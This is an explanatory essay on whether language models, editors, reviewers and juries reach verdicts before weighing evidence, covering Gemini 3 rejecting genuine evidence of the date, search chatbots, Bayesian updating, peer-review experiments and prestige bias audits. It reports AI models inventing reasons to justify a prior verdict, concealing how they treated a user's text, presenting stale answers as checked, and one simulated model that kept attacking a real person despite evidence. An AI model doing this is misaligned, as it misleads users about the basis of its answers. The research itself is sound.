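# Do language models judge claims before examining the evidence they cite?

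## What does it mean to judge a claim before examining the evidence?

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and then continues whatever text it receives. People use language models to check factual claims, review scientific papers and criticise arguments. The model returns a verdict (true, false, accept, reject, a score), usually with some sources or reasons. It may already have had an answer from its training and found sources to fit it afterwards, although most readers will assume that the verdict came from the sources. People also judge claims before examining the evidence. Psychologists have long studied confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and interpreting evidence in favour of what one already thinks, and journal editors turn down some papers without sending them to reviewers, which is called desk rejection.

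Google's Gemini 3 illustrated the problem in November 2025, when it dismissed genuine evidence of what year it was. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model a day before its release on 18 November, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* (2025) reprints Karpathy's own account. When Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025, it answered that he was trying to trick it. He gave it articles and images from 2025, and it replied that he had faked them all with generative AI. It listed the "dead giveaways" in genuine Wikipedia entries and cited tiny details in the thumbnails of real Google Image Search results as signs of AI generation. Karpathy later noticed that he had left the Google Search tool switched off. When he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted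 the date. Storyboard18 reported that the model's training data ended in 2024, before any of the material Karpathy had shown it.

This is one user's anecdote, and Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version with an outdated system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which come before the user's messages). But other users reported similar behaviour. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit her text, then read the summary of its reasoning that Google displays. The reasoning treated the newsletter as fiction, partly because the date in the system prompt, 18 November 2025, seemed to be in the future. The reply contained the edits Blair wanted but gave no sign that the model had treated her newsletter as fiction. Another user found that the doubts extended to web search results, so turning search on apparently did not fully fix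 the problem.

### Access, order and dependence

Saying that Gemini "ignored the evidence" conflates three questions that can have different answers and need different tests.

Access means that the model opened the source and the source's text reached its input. A trace, a record of the model's searches and opened pages, usually shows whether this happened. In January 2026, Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, a few hours after the American raid, and ChatGPT answered that it had not happened. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked the same question two days after the raid and got the right answer because ChatGPT ran a search this time. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blamed the automatic routing that determines for each query whether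 a search is worth the cost and delay.

Order concerns whether the model reached its verdict before examining the source. This is harder to establish, since a model can settle on an answer without writing it down. An early verdict may also change. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose batches of laboratory experiments and stated which conditions they expected to work. Their stated beliefs changed most when the first data arrived, and that change replaced most of their starting view.

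A verdict depends on the evidence if different evidence would have produced a different verdict. To test this, someone has to remove, reverse or alter the evidence and ask the model again. Even a complete trace of the original run can't establish dependence, because it doesn't show what the model would have concluded from different evidence.

The table shows some ways in which the answers come apart. The last two rows are invented.

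| Case | Access: did the judge open the source? | Order: did the verdict come first? | Dependence: would other evidence change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT denies Maduro's capture (CJR) | Apparently not | Yes | It could not depend on news that never arrived; a later search gave the opposite answer |
| Gemini 3 calls Karpathy's articles fake | Yes | Yes | The articles had no effect; search results did |
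| Models plan laboratory experiments | Yes | Yes, as an early guess | Yes |
| A reviewer reads a whole paper with an open mind, then goes by the author's reputation | Yes | No | No |
| A fact-checker reads a source and decides from what it contains | Yes | No | Yes |

The columns are linked in one fixed way, because a verdict cannot depend on the contents of a page the judge never received, though it can depend on the page's title or a search snippet. Apart from that, the answer to one question settles very little about the others.

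Dependence on the evidence comes closest to what a reader of the verdict needs to know, but it doesn't prove good judgement. Zhang and Stadie (2026) found in *One Fabrication Is Enough* that a single invented news article reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had opposed it, and that models asked to spot fabrications also flagged nearly half of the genuine news.

### Where an early verdict comes from

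A model receives its prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The survey *Beyond the Parameters* (2026) defines the model's context as this visible sequence. Anything the model uses must be in the context or in its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training.

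The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples during pre-training, the first and largest stage. The weights retain parametric knowledge from these examples, which the model can state without looking anything up. This knowledge stops at the training cutoff, which is why *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models as "frozen snapshots of world knowledge".

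Nothing in this procedure waits for evidence. Given a bare claim and the question "true or false?", the model computes a probability for each answer from the wording of the claim and whatever its weights hold. The result is a closed-book verdict, and it need not rest on any memory of the facts. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), a model judged 800 false claims about eight events from after its training cutoff and named its basis for each one. For events such as the Paris Olympics and the Baltimore bridge collapse, it reported no reliable basis for 55% to 63% of the claims. For the 2024 World Economic Forum the share was only 17%. Conspiracy stories about the Forum are older than the cutoff, so the model could reject new claims about a meeting it had no record of. (These are the model's own reports about itself, and nobody checked them against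 its training data.)

*The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a starker case, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to verify a set of winning lottery numbers from more than two decades ago. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it had no official database to check and that such specific numbers were probably a made-up test, and it answered "False".

Developers supply outside sources to get round the limits of parametric knowledge. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents and places them in the context before the model answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q*, given a document collection *D*, as a sum over the documents *d*:

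P(a | q, D) = Σ P(a | q, d) × P(d | q, D)

The last term is the probability that the search system returns document *d*. The term before it is the probability that the model gives answer *a* after reading *d*, computed with the same weights that produced the closed-book verdict. If reading a document never changes the probability of an answer, then P(a | q, d) equals P(a | q) for every document. Since the retrieval probabilities add up to one, the whole sum then equals the closed-book probability, and the system's answer does not depend on its sources even though it has full access to them. Real systems fall somewhere between that extreme and full use of what they retrieve. For instance, models frequently ignore relevant material in the middle of a long input, an effect that *SoK* (2026) lists among the reasons why adding more text to the context is not enough.

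A search agent is a model that runs its own searches and opens pages over many steps before it answers. A view it forms early can influence which pages it looks for and how it reads them.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without a chain of thought first answered "sugar cube" and then explained each line to fit, arguing that a white cube looks dark once it is in coffee. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. The sugar cube answer is an example of post-rationalization, reaching an answer first and then finding reasons for it.

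New information in the prompt can also change one part of a model's behaviour and leave another part alone. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two methods to measure what year a model takes to be the present. They asked the model directly, and they inferred the year from its verbs. After "In 1960 there", a model continues with "was", and at some later year it switches to "is" or "will". A system prompt naming a different year changed the stated year 94.6% of the time, but changed the year implied by the verbs only 1.7% of the time. These were open models, mostly small ones, so the result does not explain Gemini's behaviour. It does suggest that a model may keep older associations even after it has been told the date and has repeated it.

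The same kind of gap can matter much more than a wrong year. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed a security incident in simulation and added up to sixteen pieces of evidence that the model's target was a real person outside the exercise. The model's answers to direct questions changed, but it kept attacking in every sample.

### When an unchanged verdict is correct

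Forming a view before examining the evidence is not in itself a fault, because background knowledge is evidence too. A judge who set it aside for each new document would end up agreeing with whichever document came last. Bayes' rule gives the right way to combine background knowledge with new evidence. The updated odds that a claim is true equal the prior odds multiplied by the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

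Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%. Evidence that is only 3 times as likely raises them to 3 to 9, or 25%. A judge who has to answer "true" or "false" should therefore switch from "false" to "true" in the first case but not the second. Evidence 9 times as likely would make the odds even.

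Suppose a model reads a source and still answers "false". That answer is a mistake given the strong evidence but correct given the weak evidence, and someone who sees only the unchanged verdict cannot tell which has happened. Even the weak evidence should have raised the probability from 10% to 25%, but the answer "false" does not show that change.

By this arithmetic, Gemini's first replies to Karpathy were less absurd than they sound. A user with an image generator can fake a news page, so a pasted page is fairly weak evidence of the date, and ten pages from the same user are not independent evidence. The user does not control search results, so it is reasonable to give them more weight. Gemini's "dead giveaways" are harder to defend. The pages were genuine, so nothing in them could have given away a forgery, and the model seems to have produced these details to justify a verdict it had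 already reached.

A single unchanged verdict doesn't show that a model judged the claim before examining the evidence. A test has to pair the same claim with strong support, weak support, no support and contradicting evidence, and measure whether the verdicts change by roughly the right amount. It may also have to continue past the first answer, because identical answers can shift by different amounts when new evidence arrives. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin. For an observer who starts with no view of the coin's bias, one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both predict heads with a probability of 50%. After one more head, the prediction rises to 60% for the short record but only to about 51% for the long one.

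The nine models Li and colleagues tested did not weigh recorded evidence well. Depending on the model, a written-out record of 64 tosses counted as much as 20 to 53 new ones, and a summary of the same counts counted as much as 9 to 151. When a reasoning step first added the counts to the context, the models gave both forms close to the correct weight of 64 tosses. A test that presents its evidence in only one format may therefore measure the effect of that format.

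Another approach is to look at many cases together. A judge who follows Bayes' rule cannot predict which way the next piece of evidence will move them, because if they could, they should have moved already. Over many claims, the starting view should therefore not predict the direction of the change. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a measure. A separate model scored how strongly each answer leaned at successive steps of reasoning, and the researchers fitted a line that uses the starting score to predict the change. A slope of zero is consistent with Bayes' rule. A positive slope, which they call belief entrenchment, means that views that start high tend to drift higher compared with those that start low.

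He et al. found a positive slope in 51 of 54 set-ups that used a chain of thought, across forecasting, contested opinions and acceptance decisions on conference papers. For the paper decisions, the average slope was about 0.09 per step, so two papers that started half the scale apart would drift roughly another four percentage points apart at each step, a small effect that can accumulate. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, and the experiments concerned drift during a model's own reasoning more than its response to newly found sources. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, where models did receive new measurements, the same reasoning suggested that they overreacted to the data. Entrenchment is probably not a fixed trait of language models, so it has to be measured task by task.

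### Where the fault lies

A model is at fault if it presents a verdict as based on evidence that did not produce it. It can still form an early view, and even keep it, without doing anything wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed when it answered "False" on the lottery numbers, but its written reasoning gave the grounds for the guess, so anyone who read it could discount the answer accordingly.

Perplexity, an AI search service, gave a worse kind of answer to Wired's question about Maduro. It said the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and suggested that the user had come across misinformation or a hypothetical scenario. A company spokesperson later said the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, this meant that the system used less computation on the query and may have answered from stale data. A reader would assume that Perplexity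 had checked that day's news, but it may not have.

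## How do editors and reviewers decide without examining a paper's evidence?

Academic journals reject a large share of submissions before anyone checks their evidence. Editors do this openly and journals keep records of it, so researchers have counted these early decisions and sometimes run experiments on the people who make them.

### Desk rejection

An editor normally sees a submission first. At the journal *Biological Conservation*, for example, the editor-in-chief either rejects a new paper or passes it to another editor who knows the subject, and that editor can also reject it. The remaining papers go to peer reviewers, outside specialists who are supposed to read the whole paper and report on it.

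*Automated scholarly paper review* (2021), a survey of reviewing software, describes editors checking a paper's format, topic and fit with the journal's aims, and screening it for plagiarism, without closely examining the detailed content. *Sequential order as an extraneous factor in editorial decision* describes a broader check, in which the editor also judges the paper's perceived quality and impact. Quality and impact depend on the evidence, so an editor who has only skimmed the paper has to guess at them.

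Desk rejection rates vary widely between journals. *Correlations between submission and acceptance of papers in peer review journals* (2019) gives a rate of about 31% for *Entropy*. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025) gives 40% to 70% for many business and management journals, and *Automated scholarly paper review* gives about 60% for *Nature* and 80% for *Nature Microbiology*. But published rates don't all measure the same thing. Manusights' *Desk Rejection Rate by Journal* (2026), a commercial compilation, lists 74.1% of papers at *Science* as not sent for review. That figure includes papers that editors turned down after advice from the journal's board of reviewing editors. The editors rejected only 28.1% outright.

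There is less evidence on how quickly editors decide. Journal Metrics, an advice site for authors, reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* often rejects papers within 48 hours, based mainly on the abstract and a summary of key points. If that is right, the editor has seen the paper's claims and almost none of its evidence, much like a model giving a closed-book verdict. For comparison, *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (Boos, 2026) cites an average of 91 days to a first decision under traditional review.

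Primack, Descoteaux and colleagues (2019), in *Are scientific editors reliable gatekeepers of the publication process?*, asked ten editors of *Biological Conservation* to judge the same forty manuscripts. A year earlier, the journal's editors had sent twenty of them out for review and rejected the other twenty without review. The ten editors did not know the earlier decisions. At least seven of the ten agreed on 29 of the 40 manuscripts (73%). Coin tosses would have produced that much agreement on about 34% of manuscripts, so the editors were clearly responding to something in the papers. On average, 67% of them repeated an earlier decision to review and 70% repeated an earlier rejection, so about three in ten would have sent a rejected paper out for review.

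The editors did not reject papers from outside their own field more often than papers within it. Primack and colleagues take this as a sign that editors can judge each paper on its merits. But the editors may have relied on features a non-specialist can see, such as the writing or how general the topic is. Agreement between editors can't show which explanation is right, because editors who share a shortcut will agree about as well as editors who have checked the data.

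*Why do papers get desk rejected?* (Chen, 2025) followed editors' discussions of submissions at an elite life-sciences journal that desk rejects 60% to 70% of its papers each year. In a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate at which an event happens, papers were more likely to go out for review when the discussion focused on novelty and accuracy. Papers by higher-status authors were also more likely to go out for review, although the editors tried to counteract such biases. These editors did at least discuss accuracy, but they may have done so because a paper already interested them, since editors have little reason to debate the accuracy of a paper they have already decided to reject.

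Some influences on desk rejection have nothing to do with the paper. *Sequential order as an extraneous factor in editorial decision* compared decisions by the order in which manuscripts reached a large journal. Being first on the editor's list raised the probability of desk rejection by up to 7%, but had no effect on rejection after peer review. We would expect this difference if a quick judgement is easier to sway than one based on a full reading.

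Liang, Mahowald and colleagues, in *Analysis of Timing of Manuscript Submissions and Assignment of Editors and Reviewers*, studied 23,190 submissions to the biomedical journal *eLife* between 2016 and 2018, of which 6,498 went out for review. The 65 senior editors sent out 29% of manuscripts on weekdays and 24% at weekends. Individual editors' rates ranged from 9.6% to 49.3%. Differences between manuscripts could partly explain both gaps, since editors may handle different subjects and authors who submit on a Sunday may write different papers, and the analysis considered only one variable at a time. Liang and colleagues saw no sign that an editor's preceding decisions affected the next one, but they judged this by inspecting the trends, without a statistical test.

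### Same methods, different results

Unlike these studies, *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) changed the contents of a paper, and it is still the most direct test of whether people judge a paper by its conclusion.

Mahoney wrote a fake paper on whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop, a question that divided psychologists. Almost all behaviourists, who favoured using rewards to change behaviour, denied that it does. Mahoney picked 75 reviewers from the list of a leading behaviourist journal and randomly assigned them to five groups. Every group received the same introduction and methods. In one version, the rewarded children stayed more interested than a comparison group. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels on the two sets of children, so that the same tables and graph counted against rewards. A third group saw no results.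 The last two groups saw ambiguous results, with a discussion section that argued for rewards in one group and against them in the other.

Mahoney received 67 reviews. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, for the three versions without a discussion section.

| | Results favour rewards | Results count against rewards | No results shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
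| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Presentation of the data | 4.3 | 2.6 | n/a |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Reviewers rated identical methods much lower when the results contradicted their school of thought. They typically recommended accepting the paper with moderate revisions if the results supported their school, and rejecting or heavily revising it if they didn't. Papers with ambiguous results received the lowest recommendations, averaging 0.5 and 1.4, and the slant of the discussion made no clear difference.

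Some of this could be reasonable. Under Bayes' rule, a reviewer with good grounds for thinking that rewards work can treat a contrary result as some evidence that the experiment went wrong. The reviewers' response to a typing error that Mahoney had overlooked in the manuscript is harder to justify. According to the methods section, eight children had been divided into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results showed data for twelve. The error was noticed by 25% of reviewers in the favourable version and 71.4% in the unfavourable one, which works out at three of twelve reviewers and ten of fourteen. Both versions contained the same error, so the reviewers who disliked the result must have looked harder or been more willing to report what they saw.

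The groups were very small, and Mahoney inferred the reviewers' views from their connection with the journal instead of asking them. The experiment also can't show when each reviewer made up their mind, though it offers hints. Among reviewers who saw clear results, ratings of the methods and final recommendations were very strongly correlated (r = 0.94), as if one overall impression had produced both. One reviewer wrote of the favourable version, "I don't see how it could be very far off the mark," without having seen its discussion section.

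EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a later, larger randomised trial by Emerson and colleagues. They sent each of 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals one of two versions of a paper, identical except that one reported that the treatment made a difference and the other that it did not. Reviewers of the positive version were more likely to recommend publication, gave the methods higher scores and found fewer errors. This matches Mahoney's pattern in a field without the same quarrel between schools, so the bias may come partly from a general preference for positive findings.

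By contrast, *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, a newer psychology experiment, found that statistical significance did not affect how students and academics rated short descriptions of studies. Reviewers may have improved, or people may behave differently when a short description lays out a study's features. Statistical significance also differs from agreement with the reviewer's own theory, which is what Mahoney varied.

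### Planted errors

In a 1998 study, Baxt and colleagues gave reviewers a fictitious manuscript with deliberate errors. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

In the same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper. The 221 reviewers spotted about two on average, and *The Peer Review Process* reports that none spotted more than five.

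In the largest of the three studies, Schroter and colleagues (2008) took three published randomised trials, removed the authors' names and, as *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes, added nine major errors. They invited 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that there were also five minor errors, that between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper, and that the average number of major errors they found ranged from 2.58 to 3.0. On average, reviewers therefore missed at least two thirds of the major errors.

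Reviewers who reported few errors may still have examined the papers. Some may have read every line but lacked the statistical training to see the problem. Others may have found two fatal errors, recommended rejection and seen no point in listing the rest. Baxt's result is a stronger sign that reviewers didn't examine the evidence, because comparing a paper's conclusions with its results is about the least that this can involve. A reviewer who never noticed the mismatch can't have taken it into account in the verdict. Still, a count of the errors reviewers caught and reported doesn't show whether they reached a verdict first.

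### Copied misprints

Authors also judge a paper each time they cite it to support a claim. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used only the mistakes in authors' reference lists to estimate how many had read the papers they cited.

They studied a famous physics paper with about 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints among the 196, and the most popular one appeared 78 times. If someone gets one digit of a four-digit page number wrong, the chance that a second person makes the same slip independently is tiny (Simkin and Roychowdhury put it at about one in 10,000). The repeats must therefore come from copying. That leaves 151 authors who demonstrably copied the reference from another paper, and 45 who made a new mistake and might have been looking at the original. Giving those 45 the benefit of the doubt, the share of readers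 *R* is roughly the number of distinct misprints *D* divided by the total number *T*:

R ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23

People who copy can also make fresh mistakes, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model to allow for this. Each new author finds the reference in some earlier paper, then reads the original with probability *R* or copies the reference with probability 1 − *R*. Either way, there is a small chance of adding a new misprint. Once the share of misprinted citations has settled down, the model gives

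R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D)

where *N* is the total number of citations. This comes to 0.22. A version that does not assume the share has settled gives 0.17, and the headline estimate is that about 20% of citing authors read the original.

The method's weak point is its assumption that anyone who copies a reference has not read the paper. A physicist might study a paper closely, then paste the reference from a colleague's bibliography because that is quicker than typing it. The method would count this person as a non-reader. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as writing it out from the original, and that anyone who tracked down the paper through a misprinted reference would probably have noticed the mistake. Both arguments are plausible, but Simkin and Roychowdhury give no data for them.

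They also define a "reader" broadly, as anyone who at least consulted a trusted source, such as the original or a reliable database, when compiling the references. This makes the inference much safer but changes the finding. The 80% are people who copied a reference, and some of them may have read the paper. Some of the 20% may have taken the reference from a database and read nothing.

Earlier counts of copied errors vary widely. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* describes one case in which 23% of citing papers repeated an error from a well-known book, and another in which the figure was 86%, based on only seven papers. The misprints are good evidence that copying is common, but much weaker evidence about how many authors read what they cite.

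### Juries that vote first

Juries have to hear the evidence before they deliberate, so they all have access to it, and researchers can observe whether they vote first or discuss the evidence first. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington studied this in their 1983 book *Inside the Jury*. They showed the same videotaped murder trial to 69 mock juries recruited from real jury pools, according to Saltzburg's *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science* (1985). Verdict-driven juries voted early and argued in factions, while evidence-driven juries put off voting and began by going through the evidence together. In a review of jury research, Devine, Clayton and colleagues give the split as 28% verdict-driven, 35% evidence-driven and 38% mixed.

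*Are Twelve Heads Better Than One?* (Ellsworth, 1989) showed a slightly altered version of the same tape to eighteen mock juries and analysed their first hour of discussion. Half of the juries began with a vote. Those that waited talked more, spent more time on the important issues and brought out more facts. Hastie and colleagues' explanation is that people who have voted in public feel committed to their position and spend their time defending it.

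These juries chose their own style, so something else about their members could explain the difference. It is also unclear whether waiting produced better verdicts. Ellsworth's juries reached no verdicts in the hour they had, and Saltzburg argues that a reasonable jury could have returned any of the four verdicts available in that trial. In a 1991 experiment that Devine and colleagues describe, Kameda assigned the style instead, requiring some juries to form personal judgements before any discussion and others to work through the legal criteria together. The assigned style changed the verdicts, but the direction of the change depended on whether the law required both criteria or only one.

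An early opinion can also affect how a person reads the evidence that follows. In a study by the psychologists Carlson and Russo, 248 students watched a video telling them to avoid hasty conclusions, then received the materials of a mock trial. As they went along, they recorded which side each piece of evidence supported and which verdict they favoured. According to Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions*, 75% still showed some distortion of the evidence towards the side they favoured.

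### The case for shortcuts

Editors have good reason to decide quickly, because there are not enough reviewers. If *eLife* had sent each of the 16,692 papers it held back between 2016 and 2018 to two reviewers, it would have needed more than 33,000 additional reviews. Submissions can also grow much faster than the supply of reviewers. Boos notes that NeurIPS, a large AI conference, received 21,575 papers in 2025, up from 17,491 a year earlier. *Tenure Under Pressure* describes editors responding to such surges by desk rejecting more papers. Authors can benefit from quick decisions too, because they are allowed to submit to only one journal at a time. A commenter in *Desk Rejection Comments Revisited*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, wrote that a rejection in two weeks without comments is better than one in eight months with them.

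Many rejections also don't require checking the evidence. An editor can see from the abstract that a paper on coral reefs doesn't belong in an economics journal, and rejecting it implies nothing about whether its findings are true. But this justifies fewer rejections than it might seem to. Manusights' *why manuscripts get rejected* cites an analysis of one journal in which only 109 of 627 desk-rejection reports (17.4%) mentioned scope. At *Biological Conservation*, the editor-in-chief had already confirmed that all forty manuscripts in the experiment were within scope and of acceptable quality, but the handling editors still desk rejected half of them.

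In the remaining cases, editors make a quick guess about a paper's quality, and they may reject good work. Journal Metrics mentions an analysis of three leading journals, which had desk rejected most of the papers in the sample that later proved the most influential. Editors who accept so few papers will inevitably turn away some good ones. Quick screening may also deter good submissions. *The Gatekeeper Effect* (2023), a mathematical model concerned mainly with hiring, suggests that a biased first screening discourages good candidates from applying. It recommends leniency at the desk towards novices and papers far from a journal's usual literature.

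A desk rejection is therefore easiest to defend when the editor presents it as a decision about how to use the journal's time. A shortage of reviewers doesn't excuse an AI fact-checker for skipping the evidence, because an answer of "false" is a claim about the world.

### Which methods work on a machine

Mahoney's design transfers best to language models. Mahoney had to compare different people, because someone who had reviewed one version of the paper would remember it when reviewing the other. A model can judge each version in a separate session without that memory, and researchers can repeat each session hundreds of times. They can also deliberately put the same error in both versions, as Mahoney did by accident, and see whether the model finds it more often when the results contradict its existing position.

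Planting errors in papers also works as a test of language models, but the papers must have been written after the model's training cutoff or never released. Schroter and colleagues altered trials that journals had already published. A model may have learned the originals in training and could recognise the alterations from memory.

Asking a model for the same judgement ten times, as was done with editors at *Biological Conservation*, is easy but even less informative than asking editors, because ten runs of one model share the same weights and may agree for reasons unrelated to the paper. A paper's position in a queue matters only if several papers are in the model's context together.

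When a trace is available, we have less need to infer from misprints what a model read. Without one, a copied mistake is still a useful clue. If a model cites an original study but repeats an error found only in a later summary, it probably relied on the summary or on something it learned in training. As with the physicists, that would not prove that it never opened the original.

The jury experiments suggest telling a model to set out the evidence before it gives a verdict. Observers could see when a jury took its first vote, but this instruction controls only what the model writes first, not when it settles on an answer.

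## How much do an author's name and institution change the verdict?

Mahoney kept a paper's methods fixed and changed its results. To measure the effect of reputation, researchers keep the whole text fixed and change only a label, such as the author's name, university or nationality. They assign the labels at random, so if the average verdict differs by more than chance would explain, the label must have caused the difference. A difference caused by the author's name or institution is called prestige bias.

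The design comes from studies of hiring, in which researchers sent employers similar CVs under different names. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Researchers who compare single answers can easily mistake this noise for an effect of the author's name or institution.

### Experiments on people

The best-known experiment, reported in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (1982), had no control group. Peters and Ceci chose twelve published articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed that an article had already been published. The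 other nine articles went through review, and the journals rejected eight of them, often citing serious flaws in the methods.

Critics pointed out that Peters and Ceci had not resubmitted any articles under the original names. The journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions. If they had rejected articles at random at that rate, the chance of at least eight rejections out of nine would have been 0.8⁹ + 9 × 0.2 × 0.8⁸, or about 44%. The result reflects badly on peer review, but it could easily have happened if the names made no difference and reviewers disagreed a lot.

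Blank (1991) randomly assigned about 1,500 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to either single-blind review, in which referees see the authors' names, or double-blind review, in which they don't. Referees were more critical when they did not know the author. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, write that double-blind review reduced acceptance rates for authors from top-ranked institutions. But Card and DellaVigna (2017), in *What do Editors Maximize?*, cite an estimate from the same trial that it raised acceptance rates by 20 percentage points for authors at the top five departments, although they call the estimate imprecise. Blank's own summary differs somewhat from both. Authors at the very top were largely unaffected, and those at universities just below the top did worse when referees could not see their names.

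Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin found a clearer pattern at a computer science conference in 2017. Two single-blind reviewers, who saw the authors' names, and two double-blind reviewers, who did not, judged each of 500 submissions. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a recommendation to accept by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from a top company. A factor of 2.10 would raise a 25% chance of such a recommendation to about 41%. However, reviewers could first say which papers they wanted, and those who saw the names chose differently, so the two groups may not have been fully comparable.

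The largest effect comes from *Nobel and novice* (2022), in which Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper. A Nobel laureate and an early-career research associate had co-written it, so the experimenters could truthfully show either name alone. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the associate's. The odds of a rejection recommendation were about six times as high for the associate as for the laureate. The study used a single paper whose authors differed extremely in status, so the effect is probably smaller for most submissions.

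### Audits of AI reviewers

Howell and colleagues applied the same design to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. They took ten recent articles from *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal, and credited each article in turn to 40 invented authors at each of four real universities. The universities were Harvard, Stanford and a less prestigious public university in each of their states. The model acted as an editor in two prompts and as a reviewer in three. They ran every combination 50 times and added a small set of anonymous controls, for a total of 402,500 responses.

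Naming an author cut the rate of recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the 6.7% mean. The university mattered less. The rate was 0.5 points higher for authors at the two less prestigious universities than for authors at Harvard and Stanford, but still lower than for anonymous authors. This model apparently treated any name as a good sign, or a missing name as a mild warning sign. The anonymous baseline comes from only 500 responses per prompt, compared with 80,000 with names.

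Howell et al. tested many combinations of gender, race, field and university, and some would look significant by chance, so they used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. As editor, the model gave papers from the less prestigious universities lower quality scores. This effect survived the correction in all three scientific fields, but the scores were only 0.5% to 1.7% lower. The effects on rejection mostly did not survive. The exception was that the rate of rejection recommendations for women, relative to men, was 1.6 percentage points higher at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. A selective journal had already accepted all ten papers, so few were close to rejection. Howell et al. expect prestige to matter more for weaker papers, which they did not test.

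Howell et al. also describe an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues on more than 1,000 economics papers. The models could tell stronger papers from weaker ones, but they rated a paper higher when it carried the name of a top male economist or an elite university than when it was anonymous.

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested nine models on 252 machine-learning papers, attributing each paper to an author at one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities. They recorded a hard rating, which is the whole number the model gives, and a soft rating, which is the average of the scores from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. A model might give a paper 7 under both universities but come closer to giving it 8 under one of them, and only the soft rating would show this. The table gives the results of pairwise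 comparisons for five of the models, on papers the conference had accepted.

| Model | Hard rating higher with highly ranked university | Hard rating higher with lower-ranked university | Hard ratings equal | Soft rating higher with highly ranked / lower-ranked university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% | n/a |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% | 9.8% | 67.5% | 49.8% / 29.6% |
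| GPT-4o Mini | 15.3% | 6.2% | 78.5% | n/a |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% | 68.6% / 26.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% | 1.1% | 97.2% | 56.8% / 27.7% |

All nine models favoured the highly ranked universities. In the soft ratings, a difference of a hundredth of a point counts as a win, so they show a consistent direction but little about the size of the bias. The hard ratings can affect decisions on borderline papers. QwQ 32B moved 21.4% of rejected papers above the acceptance threshold when they came from a highly ranked university, compared with 17.5% when they came from a lower-ranked one. In at least 20% of comparisons, each model also gave a higher rating to an author with 100 top-tier publications than to one with none, and the reverse was rare. Some reviews openly used the affiliation, and one included the comment "so that's a good sign" about authors from Carnegie Mellon University.

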